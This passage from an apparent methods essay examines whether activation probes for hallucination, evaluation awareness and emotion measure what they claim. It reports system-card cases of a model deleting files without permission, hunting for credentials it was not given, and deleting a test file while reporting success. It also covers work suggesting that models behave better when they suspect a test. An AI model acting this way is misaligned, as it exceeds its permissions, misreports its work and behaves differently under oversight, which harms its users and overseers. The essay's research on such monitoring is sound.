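| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

EigenScore, which requires the model's activations, did slightly better than average answer length on Llama and slightly worse on Mistral. Its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may measure little besides length. Semantic entropy correlated less with length, at 0.44 and 0.63, and did better than average length on both models.

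Length can get into the labels as well. Many studies of hallucination detection have used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If P is the share of the answer's words in this series and R is the share of the reference's words, the score is

F = 2PR/(P + R),

and a common rule treats an answer as hallucinated if F is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". Then P = 1/6, R = 1 and F = 0.29, so a correct answer counts as a hallucination because it is a full sentence. A detector that responds to length will agree with labels that respond to length. On one question set, the EigenScore's AUROC for Mistral was 0.873 with ROUGE labels and 0.669 with the judge's labels.

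Length can still be a useful warning sign. A model may well ramble when it lacks the information to answer, and an operator who only wants to know which answers to check can use length without measuring activations. But anyone who claims that activations reveal hallucination should show that they improve detection beyond what word count alone achieves.

One way to rule out length as a cue is to compare only answers of similar length. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its answers to 85% in the longest fifth. Within the fifths, length predicted hallucination with an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. Splitting the answers into fifths therefore removed most of length's predictive power, and a detector that still works within them must be using something else. The uncertainty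 scores in that study showed no consistent dependence on length, so the EigenScore's problem isn't universal.

Length can itself reflect another cue, such as the type of question. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that describe chest X-rays and found that answer length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and the type of case raised this only to 0.858. But when each type of question was analyzed separately, the AUROC for length was 0.789 for clinical reasoning, 0.645 for open-ended questions and 0.449 for narrowly targeted ones. Length predicted hallucinations well overall partly because some types of question produced both longer answers and more errors.

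Partial correlation is another way to separate length from correctness. For a confidence score s, a length l and correctness c, it is

r(s,l given c) = (r_sl − r_sc r_lc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_lc²)).

Suppose confidence correlates −0.20 with length and 0.50 with correctness, and length correlates −0.40 with correctness. The numerator of the partial correlation between confidence and length, controlling for correctness, is then −0.20 − (0.50 × −0.40) = 0. In this case, confidence is lower for long answers only because long answers are more often wrong. *The First Token Knows* (2026) reports nearly this pattern for a confidence score on one question set, where controlling for correctness shrank the correlation with length in Llama from −0.16 to −0.02. On another set it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, so some dependence on length itself remained.

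The detector in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) passes the length test. It is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs alongside Qwen3-4B, trained to report when the model includes details the user never gave, such as a travel date, in a request to a software tool. Its AUROC was 0.966 overall and ranged from 0.955 to 0.980 across four bands of length. Among the longest tenth of requests it was 0.865, but there were only 31 of these.

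They also tested two text-only baselines. Checking whether the details appeared anywhere in the conversation gave an AUROC of 0.670, and a separate language model trained to judge the text reached 0.915. This judge wasn't exploiting a surface cue, because whether the user gave a date is a fact about the conversation. But its success means that access to Qwen's activations added only about 0.05. With a second base model, the adapter's advantage nearly vanished on unfamiliar tools, where its AUROC fell from 0.926 to 0.649 and the text judge scored 0.630.

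### Awareness of a test or recognition of its format

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, so researchers have trained probes to detect "evaluation awareness". They usually take test prompts from benchmarks and ordinary prompts from chat logs. The two sets differ in almost every surface feature, as well as in whether they are tests.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two differences by using four sets of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. Two were the usual sets: questions from benchmarks such as MMLU, and users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. For the third, a language model rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The fourth contained opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of everyday dialogues. The median benchmark question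 was 248 characters long and the median chat message 113, so Devbunova matched their lengths by sampling chat messages from 30 length bands.

A standard probe was trained on the first two sets, and a paired probe was trained on all four. The table shows how often each probe, using layer 24, classified a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
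| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue lines from MuTual | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's scores followed the format almost perfectly. Rewriting chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had practically no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the style. A multiple-choice question does look like a test, and it is reasonable to expect a model aware of tests to suspect one, but a probe that responds to the template is measuring resemblance to a benchmark. It would miss a test disguised as an ordinary chat, which is the kind a safety team most needs to know whether the model has noticed.

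Devbunova interprets the paired probe's success as evidence that the probe learned the concept of being tested. The result shows that Llama's activations contain something besides format that separates the two classes. But the test prompts were a held-out fifth of the same four sets, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. Both "ordinary use" sets began as ShareGPT messages, and neither "test" set did. The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely, since the opening line of an everyday conversation contains hardly anything to suggest a test. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use. A text-only classifier trained on the same four sets would show how well wording alone distinguishes the sources.

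### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

Some researchers avoid mismatched sources by putting the same task in two framings, one that announces a test and one that describes ordinary use. The difference between the average activations under the two framings gives a direction, with no further fitting. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines how much this direction depends on the wording of the framings. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and used all 36 possible pairs with identical tasks.

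Computing the direction from the same pair of framings on two different halves of the tasks gave results with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions computed from different pairs of framings had a similarity of only about 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees. A researcher who checked reliability by changing only the tasks would therefore find the direction almost perfectly stable and miss that another wording gives a very different one.

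Noël scored each model by using the directions to separate 400 other prompts, labelled as testing or deployment, and taking the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| across the layers. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for two pairs of framings. Both pairs use the same announcement of a monitored trial and differ only in the description of ordinary use.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
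|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a job for a user | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 |

With the first description, awareness seems to grow with model size (a correlation of 0.94 with the logarithm of size). With the second, it seems to shrink (−0.82). Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and 21 were positive. Two published studies had disagreed about whether such scores rise or fall with size, and both results lie within this range.

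When Noël split the 400 prompts in half, the slopes from the two halves agreed well across the 36 pairs, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 for the full set. So the slope is a fairly stable consequence of the wording, even though correlations over four models are normally too noisy to trust. Positive and negative slopes also both appeared in two other model families.

More test prompts can't fix this. The reliability of a comparison between models is approximately

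V_m / (V_m + V_mf/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(kn)),

where V_m is the variance between models, V_mf is the variance from models responding differently to different framings, V_mi is the same for sets of test prompts, V_r is the remainder, k is the number of framings and n is the number of sets of test prompts. With one framing and one set, the reliability for the Qwen2.5 models was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that a respectable 0.80 would take about nine framings, and only if the real differences between models are as large as the published scores imply. These figures come from four models and one author's set of framings, and the single-framing reliability in the other families went as high as 0.26, so the exact numbers won't carry over.

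The 400 test prompts also contain surface cues. The "testing" ones are multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" ones are real user requests, and a classifier that counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. That classifier was trained on labelled examples of these prompts and the directions were not, so their scores aren't directly comparable. For a fairer comparison, Noël took the prompt pairs behind one published direction and randomly swapped which member of each pair was labelled as the test. The resulting directions have no consistent meaning, yet they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. When two classes look so different, even an arbitrary direction will often separate them to some extent.

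Matched training pairs do not rule out surface cues if the test classes differ on the surface. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs with framings such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six open models, it separated honesty-benchmark prompts from real user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. They acknowledge that the two kinds of prompt differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the matched pairs make a surface explanation unlikely. They also found that random directions did worse. This control is useful, but a stricter one would be a direction built from the same pairs with randomly swapped labels. Testing several other framings would show whether the 0.7 depends on the one they chose.

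### What the surviving probes were trained on

In both cases, the probes that still worked had trained on labelled examples in which the most obvious shortcut didn't help. SAPLMA and DRIFT trained on HaluBench answers, with no correct answer in the prompt to compare them with. The paired probe trained on tests and ordinary requests that each came in both formats. The standard awareness probe also trained on labels, but format predicted them so well that the probe could fit them without learning anything else. MIND and INSIDE used no labels and relied on their designers' guesses about how hallucination appears in the activations. Labels didn't guarantee success, since SAPLMA, DRIFT and HaMI all scored slightly below 0.5 on RAGTruth.

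The survivors were also tested on new items from familiar sources, which gave them an advantage. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench and tested it on the other five collections, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.60. It scored 0.31 when trained on RAGTruth and tested on HaluBench, so it tended to rank correct answers as more hallucinated than wrong ones. These figures are a rough guide, because this version of DRIFT scored only 0.80 on HaluBench itself, compared with 0.91 in the main results. Even so, they give no reason to expect a HaluBench probe to work on a company's own chatbot without labelled examples from that chatbot.

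*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a probe that passed a harder test. The researchers trained it on synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, then tested it on other datasets. They also trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same conversations, choosing the best of several designs, and it did significantly worse than the probe on the new datasets. Combining the probe with language models that read the text often worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the probe picked up some information the language models missed.

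## Changing the internal state to see whether the score matters

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the activations contain some information. The model may not use that information when it writes a reply. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the reply changes.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Suppose a layer outputs just two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Both are 1 when a statement is false and 0 when it is true, and the rest of the network computes its answer as

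y = 2h₁ + 0h₂.

A probe on h₂ has an AUROC of 1. But on a false statement, setting h₂ to 0 leaves the answer unchanged, while setting h₁ to 0 lowers y from 2 to 0. Recording h₁ and h₂ on more texts would never reveal this difference, because y correlates perfectly with both. Anyone could find the difference by reading the weights of a network this small, but in a network with billions of weights, only an intervention can reveal it in practice.

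Probes can also find information that a real network contains but doesn't use, as Ravichander and colleagues showed in a 2021 study cited in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The information may be present, for example, because the token embeddings contain it.

If h₂ always accompanies a false statement, a monitor can use it to trigger an alarm even if the model doesn't rely on it. But further training could break the link between h₂ and h₁ without changing the model's answers, and nobody would notice that the monitor had stopped working. An intervention is essential for testing a causal claim, such as the claim that a model behaves well because it has noticed a test.

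### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering, which the experiments on self-ratings also used, adds αv to the activations. The researcher first scales v to a standard length and expresses α as a fraction of the activations' usual length, so at "strength 0.1", αv is a tenth as long as a typical activation vector. The model then answers a fixed set of prompts without steering and at several positive and negative strengths. A person or judge model scores the replies without knowing the steering strength used for each.

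Ablation removes something. If v has length 1, the component of h along v is h · v, and subtracting it gives

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). But the network may never encounter a 0 in that place, and the output could change just because the value is strange. Researchers therefore often substitute the average, μ:

h′ = h − (h · v − μ)v.

If the first number averages 2.5 over ordinary texts, the result is (2.5, 4). Later layers can write the removed information back, so a thorough ablation repeats the step at every layer.

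Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. To find where a model stores the country in a question about capitals, a researcher runs "The capital of Japan is" and saves the activations at "Japan" after layer 15. They then run "The capital of France is", replace the activations at "France" with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue. Let D be the log-probability of "Tokyo" minus that of "Paris". The effect of the patch is

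(D after the patch − D for France) / (D for Japan − D for France).

If D is −6 for France, 6 for Japan and 3 after the patch, the effect is 9/12 = 0.75, so the patch moved D three quarters of the way from its France value to its Japan value.

Steering shows how changing a model's activations along a direction can affect its behaviour, and ablation shows whether its ordinary behaviour depends on that direction. Patching comes closest to showing the effect of a particular difference between two inputs, because the substituted values come from a real run.

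### Controls for an intervention

Any large enough change to a model's internal state will change its output, so the first control is to add a random direction of the same length. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) applied this control to models that process both pictures and text. Adding the direction for an emotion raised that emotion's log-probability by an average of 5.34 on one set of face photographs and 4.96 on another, while the log-probabilities of competing emotions fell on average. Random directions, and directions at right angles to the emotion directions, had average effects of at most 0.31. An increase of 5.34 multiplies a probability by about 200, and one of 0.31 multiplies it by about 1.4.

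Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat, because most of them don't correspond to anything the network represents. A direction built the same way from an irrelevant contrast is harder to beat, since it also represents something the model distinguishes.

A real effect should also change in an orderly way as the steering gets stronger. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) compared unsteered replies with replies steered at three strengths, using 80 scenarios for each of eight emotions. The emotional content of the replies rose with steering strength.

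Strong steering can reduce a model's output to nonsense, which can be mistaken for a real effect. Suppose 20% of replies are deceptive, and steering turns a random 30% of replies into gibberish, which the judge marks as not deceptive. The deception rate falls to 14% even if the direction has nothing to do with deception. Researchers should score coherence separately and leave out steering strengths at which it drops.

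Researchers should also choose the outcome in advance. If they measure many behaviours, some will appear to change by chance, just as some voxels appeared active in the salmon scan, and researchers can usually find a story to explain such a result.

### Emotion probes in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, includes both emotion probes and measures of evaluation awareness. To build the emotion probes, the researchers ran the model on synthetic stories whose characters felt particular emotions, and contrasted the activations to get a direction for each emotion. They then measured the model's activations along these directions at the token just before its reply and during longer replies.

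The best validation comes from an experiment on destructive actions. The researchers collected real coding sessions in which the model had done something drastic without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript just before the destructive step, had an early version of the model continue from there, and steered it with different directions.

| Direction added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
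|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
| Careful character, such as "cautious" and "perfectionist" | More | Fewer |

Transcripts without steering showed the same pattern. On average, readings for positive emotions were higher, and readings for negative emotions and carefulness were lower, before a destructive action than before a turn in which the model stopped to think. So steering along these directions can change the behaviour, and readings taken without steering also correlate with it.

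Anthropic tested many directions and reported the groups with reliable effects, so some of the individual effects may be overstated. It doesn't describe testing random directions in this experiment, but general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results, because positive and negative emotions had opposite effects. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion directions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it reason first. A safety team that took a high "peaceful" reading as reassuring would have been wrong in these sessions.

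The same investigation shows why researchers need to test several steering strengths. In one transcript, the model was hunting for login credentials it had not been given, and an SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Steering against the feature made the model ignore the credentials and work by ordinary means. Steering moderately towards it also reduced the hunting, but this time because the model recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In other settings, moderate steering towards such features increased bad behaviour, and stronger steering led to refusals. A researcher who tested only one strength could have concluded either that such a feature promotes misbehaviour or that it prevents it.

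The evidence that the probes agree with other measures is weaker. The researchers asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending, and had a judge model rate the emotions in its replies. Probe scores correlated with these ratings at 0.18 for calm and up to 0.46 for valence (how positive or negative an emotion is), so the two measures shared between 3% and 21% of their variance. Probes that matched the ratings perfectly would be redundant, since anyone could read the text instead. But the replies that the probes scored as more negative than the judge did tended to be ones in which the model described an emotion without expressing it. In one, the model wrote that its state was "not distress exactly", and the depression score was two standard deviations above average, but the probe may have been responding to the topic.

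The evidence linking the probes' scores to the models' choices is also mixed. When four Claude models chose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600, their preferences correlated with the probes' arousal score (how intense an emotion is) at 0.35 to 0.43, and with the valence score at −0.14 to 0.22. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic cites valence as a score that correlates with preferences and treats this as a reason to trust the model's self-reports somewhat more. The figures support that argument for arousal but hardly for valence.

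Anthropic concludes that Claude Mythos Preview represents its circumstances less negatively than earlier models did. Rewording 90 of the questions positively lowered the sadness score only from 0.014 to 0.007, while the figure for the comparison with distressed users was 0.043. The company warns that the probes detect emotion concepts for any character in the text, including the user, and mostly reflect the immediate context, and it doesn't treat them as evidence for or against subjective experience. A low sadness score just before a reply is therefore best read as a forecast of the emotional content of the next few sentences. The steering results show that such content can affect what the model does.

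### Signs that the model suspects a test

Anthropic used two methods to study evaluation awareness. One was a probe built from prompts that describe a situation as a test and prompts that describe the same situation without calling it a test. The other was an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe the content of a single token's activations in words. Anthropic notes that verbalisers can invent details, but regards repeated mentions of a concept across several tokens as solid evidence.

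Anthropic applied the verbaliser to simulated conversations from its behavioural tests, after removing those that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. The output showed no sign of awareness of being tested in 83.0% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, which the model usually didn't put into words. In 465 transcripts of real coding work, only 7 of about 2,700 turns showed any awareness. The difference is in the expected direction, but coding sessions also differ from the test conversations in topic and style, and Anthropic acknowledges that high-stakes real conversations might produce more false alarms.

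The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser. Anthropic describes four conversations that both methods flagged and says the agreement makes it more confident in these cases. But if two unrelated methods flagged 5% and 7.6% of turns, they would both flag about 38 in every 10,000 by chance, so a few shared examples add little unless we also know how often the methods agree overall.

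In another case, the model deleted a test file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for awareness of a grader was active. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbaliser and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned one. That may be right, but if a missing feature doesn't count against a claim, an active feature should count for less in its favour. Anthropic didn't test whether this apparent awareness affected the model's behaviour.

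It did run such a test on evaluation awareness more generally. Suppressing three related directions in an early version of the model made it mention being tested less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and the steered model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering. Control directions, taken from irrelevant contrasts such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it, had smaller or non-significant effects.

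The result could mean that some of the model's good behaviour depends on suspecting a test. It could also mean that the directions partly represent general caution, so changing them would make a model less careful whether or not it had noticed a test.

### What later system cards changed

Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed as training continued. A direction validated on one version of a model may therefore not be valid on a later one, so researchers need to repeat the intervention on the version they want to describe.

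Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compared three measures of evaluation awareness: a combination of three probes, a verbaliser, and the model's rating when asked afterwards whether the conversation was a test. All three were higher for simulated tests than for real coding sessions, and higher for more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with one another. For tests adapted from real coding sessions, the probe scores were comparable to those for actual sessions, while the verbaliser scores and the model's ratings were markedly higher. The conclusion about whether these realistic tests fooled the model therefore depends on the method. Anthropic accepts that evaluation awareness may have several aspects, or that some of the measures may be noisy or flawed.

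Some outside evidence suggests that awareness of being tested has several aspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divided a model's written remarks about being tested into those about its abilities and those about its safety. On one set of requests, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its remarks described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when they described a test of its boundaries. A single "awareness" score would combine these two kinds of remarks, even though they go with opposite behaviour.

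The June card also reports a more cautious intervention, with a tenth of the steering strength and five control directions. Only one of the three awareness directions had a clear effect, reducing mentions of testing and increasing misaligned behaviour. The control directions had effects of "comparable or smaller magnitude" on misaligned behaviour, so part of the increase may come from steering in general. The drop in mentions of testing is better evidence, because the controls had no consistent effect on it. Even so, with only five controls, the permutation formula can't give a p-value below 1/6. Weak steering also makes real effects harder to detect, so the difference from April doesn't show that the newer model relies less on awareness.

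Anthropic acknowledges that the directions may mix evaluation awareness with other things. Aranguri and Bloom found that one direction may also make a model more conversational and friendly, and some of Anthropic's own experiments supported this finding. Misbehaviour increased most on two measures that Anthropic had newly highlighted for this analysis: accepting claims of authority that the model couldn't verify, and bypassing approval steps. If Anthropic chose these measures after seeing the results, the increases are probably overstated.

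Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a model whose awareness they control. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, and shows that steering can make it act as if it were deployed. The researchers knew what the unaware behaviour should look like, so they could check that steering had restored it. Awareness that arises in ordinary training may be less clear-cut. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* uses probes and steering to study test awareness in open-weight models, so other teams can rerun the experiments.

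Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still has a section on model internals but, unlike the June card, no section on emotion probes. Its welfare assessment relies mainly on interviews, choices and the emotions the model expresses in text.

### Backup routes and dormant routes

An intervention can give the wrong answer even with good controls. Suppose two components, a and b, both detect a harmful request, and the model refuses if either is active:

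refusal = max(a, b).

An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the removed component, because another component may serve as a backup. Suppose a model refuses a request when either of two components, a or b, equals 1. When both equal 1, removing only one changes nothing. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither, although removing both stops the refusals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites McGrath and colleagues, who found such backups in language models in 2023 and named the phenomenon the "hydra effect". Testing every pair of components would catch simple cases, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and therefore 523,776 pairs.

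Patching can produce the opposite error. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can activate a pathway other than the one the network normally uses. A layer with two numbers is enough to see how. The first, x₁, is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, but no later layer reads it. The second, x₂, is 0 for every ordinary input, though a later layer would respond if it changed. Now patch only the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2, from a true statement into a false one. The activations start at (−1, 0), and the patch adds (1, 1):

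(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The network never uses x₂ on ordinary inputs, but the patch has set it to 1. This changes the output, so the diagonal direction seems to carry the truth of the statement. Patching both numbers in full gives (1, 0) and has no effect, which reveals the error. When patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole layer that contains it, the patch has probably activated a route the network doesn't normally use.

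A more ambitious method, causal abstraction, tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers map the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations, make matching changes to both, and check that the outputs still agree. Agreement is evidence that the network carries out the algorithm if each variable has to correspond to a single direction. But a sufficiently flexible mapping can produce agreement even when the network doesn't carry out the algorithm. A random network usually gives each input its own pattern of activations, so the mapping could assign each pattern whatever value the algorithm needs for that input. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods of this kind can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. Researchers should therefore also report how well the same mapping fits a randomised copy of the network.

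### Two explanations of one small network

Sometimes several explanations fit every result, so the results can't show which one is right. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if different values of it would always produce different data.

One example is a network that receives two inputs, A and B, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. It has two internal units, u and v, and answers yes when u − v is greater than 0.5.

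| A | B | u | v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

One explanation is that the network uses logic, where unit u means "at least one", unit v means "both", and the answer is yes when u is on and v is off. Swapping either unit's value between inputs always gives the answer this explanation predicts.

Another explanation is that the network counts how many inputs are on. The two units together represent the count as (0, 0) for none, (1, 0) for one and (1, 1) for two, and the network answers yes when the count is one. Swapping both units' values together between inputs always gives the answer this explanation predicts.

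One researcher could publish u + v as a "count score" and support it with perfect interventions, while another used equally perfect interventions to show that the network never counts. Only the setting u = 0 and v = 1 might distinguish the two explanations. The logical explanation correctly predicts "no" there, but the counting explanation doesn't assign a number to that state, and no input produces it.

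Méloux and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks and found multiple incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Large models have far more components, which leaves more room for rival explanations.

### The true mechanism or a useful model

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes much work on neural networks as a form of scientific realism, the view that research should discover the one true algorithm behind a behaviour. The paper takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a simplified model of the network, and that it is good if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

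For a realist, a score is a real measurement if it tracks a variable that the network uses in its computation. Good predictions aren't enough to show this, because u + v predicts the small network's answers perfectly and might still not be a count of anything. The realist would also want interventions that rule out rival explanations, and an account of how the variable arises and how later layers use it. Anthropic's "peaceful" direction doesn't meet this standard, because nobody has shown that the network has such a variable for peacefulness.

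A pragmatist would accept the same direction as a measurement of the risk of destructive actions if its readings predicted those actions in new sessions, with a known margin of error, and if steering still changed how often they occurred. The pragmatist wouldn't need to decide whether "peaceful" is the right name. For the small network, they would choose between the logical and counting explanations according to their purpose, and anyone who planned to alter u alone would find the logical one more useful. Both a realist and a pragmatist would reject the consultant's 0.87 because it doesn't correspond to anything in the network or predict anything.

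The best argument for realism is that knowing the true mechanism would justify more confident forecasts about situations that nobody has tested. A safety team, for example, wants to know how a model will behave when the stakes are real, and successful predictions in simulated tests may not extend that far. Pragmatists reply that if several mechanisms fit all the evidence, researchers cannot know whether they have found the true one, and mechanisms that give the same predictions for every test so far may give different ones for the next situation.

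Evaluators can apply the pragmatic standard now, provided they name the score only for what the interventions have shown. "Predicts and influences destructive actions in coding sessions" is less memorable than "peaceful", but they can check whether it holds for the next model.

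## Agreement with other measures and prediction of new behaviour

A score with a broad name like "uncertainty" or "evaluation awareness" needs wider support than one whose label covers only destructive actions in coding sessions. It should agree with other measures of the same property, agree less with measures of different properties, and help predict behaviour that was not used to build it.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

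*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out convergent and discriminant evidence in one table of correlations. Its premise is that every test score depends on both the trait being measured and the method used, such as a questionnaire or a friend's rating. Two tests may therefore agree because they measure the same trait or merely because they use the same method. To find out which, researchers have to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods.

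Suppose a researcher runs 300 prompts through a model to measure two constructs, uncertainty and suspicion of being tested. A probe scores each construct from the activations. To get a behavioural measure of each, the researcher also samples ten replies to every prompt and records how often they contradict one another (uncertainty) and how often they mention a test (suspicion). The correlations across prompts might look like this, with each measure's reliability in brackets.

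| | Uncertainty probe | Suspicion probe | Contradictory replies | Mentions of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Suspicion probe | 0.20 | (0.90) | | |
| Contradictory replies | 0.55 | 0.05 | (0.80) | |
| Mentions of a test | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | (0.70) |

The correlations between each probe and its own behaviour (0.55 and 0.50) are the convergent evidence, and they should be clearly above zero. They should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs, whether those are measured in different ways (0.10 and 0.05) or in the same way (0.20 and 0.15). Campbell and Fiske add that the constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses, but checking this takes at least three constructs.

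Now suppose the two probes correlate 0.80 with each other and 0.30 with both contradictory replies and mentions of a test. Someone who published only the uncertainty probe's correlation with contradictory replies could call it modest support. The full matrix shows that the probe correlates equally well with mentions of a test, and that it mostly measures something the other probe also measures, perhaps the length of the prompt. The wellbeing ratings failed in much the same way, because they tracked a model's interest probe more closely than its wellbeing probe.

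Campbell and Fiske found many such failures in published research. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst measured in an activity wheel correlated 0.87, about as highly as each did with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger measured in the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in a box where the rat had to cross an obstruction. The wheel seems to have measured running more than either drive. A test of "social intelligence" failed because it agreed too well with tests of general mental alertness. Three of its subtests correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of mental alertness.

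The comparisons with other constructs are much harder to pass than the test against zero. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the matrix to six facets of personality in simulated users, using 360 tests. In 99% of the tests, the correlation between two measures of the same facet was significantly above zero. In 79%, it exceeded the correlations between different facets measured in different ways, and in 71%, it exceeded those between different facets measured in the same way. Only 68% met all three requirements.

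Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the same reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or were too sensitive to formatting, and compared how the others ranked the models. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, agreement between two benchmarks was predicted much better by whether both used a judge model for scoring than by whether they were said to measure the same concept.

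Some benchmarks also correlated more strongly with measures of something else than with measures of what they were meant to test. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A probe trained on benchmark labels could have the same problem. Probes built from the same texts by the same recipe share a method, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they measure the intended construct.

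### The ceiling that unreliability sets

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures even when they track exactly the same thing. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the constructs, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

Independent measurement errors in X and Y don't change how the two vary together, but they make each vary more. A correlation divides the first quantity by the second, so the errors weaken it. Since a true correlation can't exceed 1, reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 limit the observed correlation to √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.65. An observed correlation of 0.30 would then correspond to a true one of 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46. Measures with shared errors, such as two scores that both rise with text length, can exceed this limit.

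The ceiling also affects discriminant evidence. An unreliable score correlates weakly with everything, so a low correlation between two unreliable scores doesn't show that they measure different things. Noël found a reliability of 0.018 for a single pair of framings. At that reliability, even a perfect measure of awareness would be expected to correlate with the score at no more than √0.018, or about 0.13.

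### Several kinds of evaluation awareness

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked whether different measures of awareness rank models in the same order. They compared six measures, each giving one number per model, on 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how three of the measures correlated with a fourth, the model's success at classifying 500 chat transcripts as tests or ordinary use.

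| Measure | Rank correlation with classifying transcripts |
|---|---|
| Recognising tests when format and purpose vary separately | −0.18 |
| A probe's success at separating test from deployment questions | −0.11 |
| How far framing changes compliance with harmful requests | −0.79 |

Of the 15 correlations among the six measures, only one, −0.79, was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising tests were less swayed when a harmful request was framed with a phrase such as "this is a hypothetical situation". Model size doesn't explain the link, because the correlation was still −0.77 after controlling for the number of parameters.

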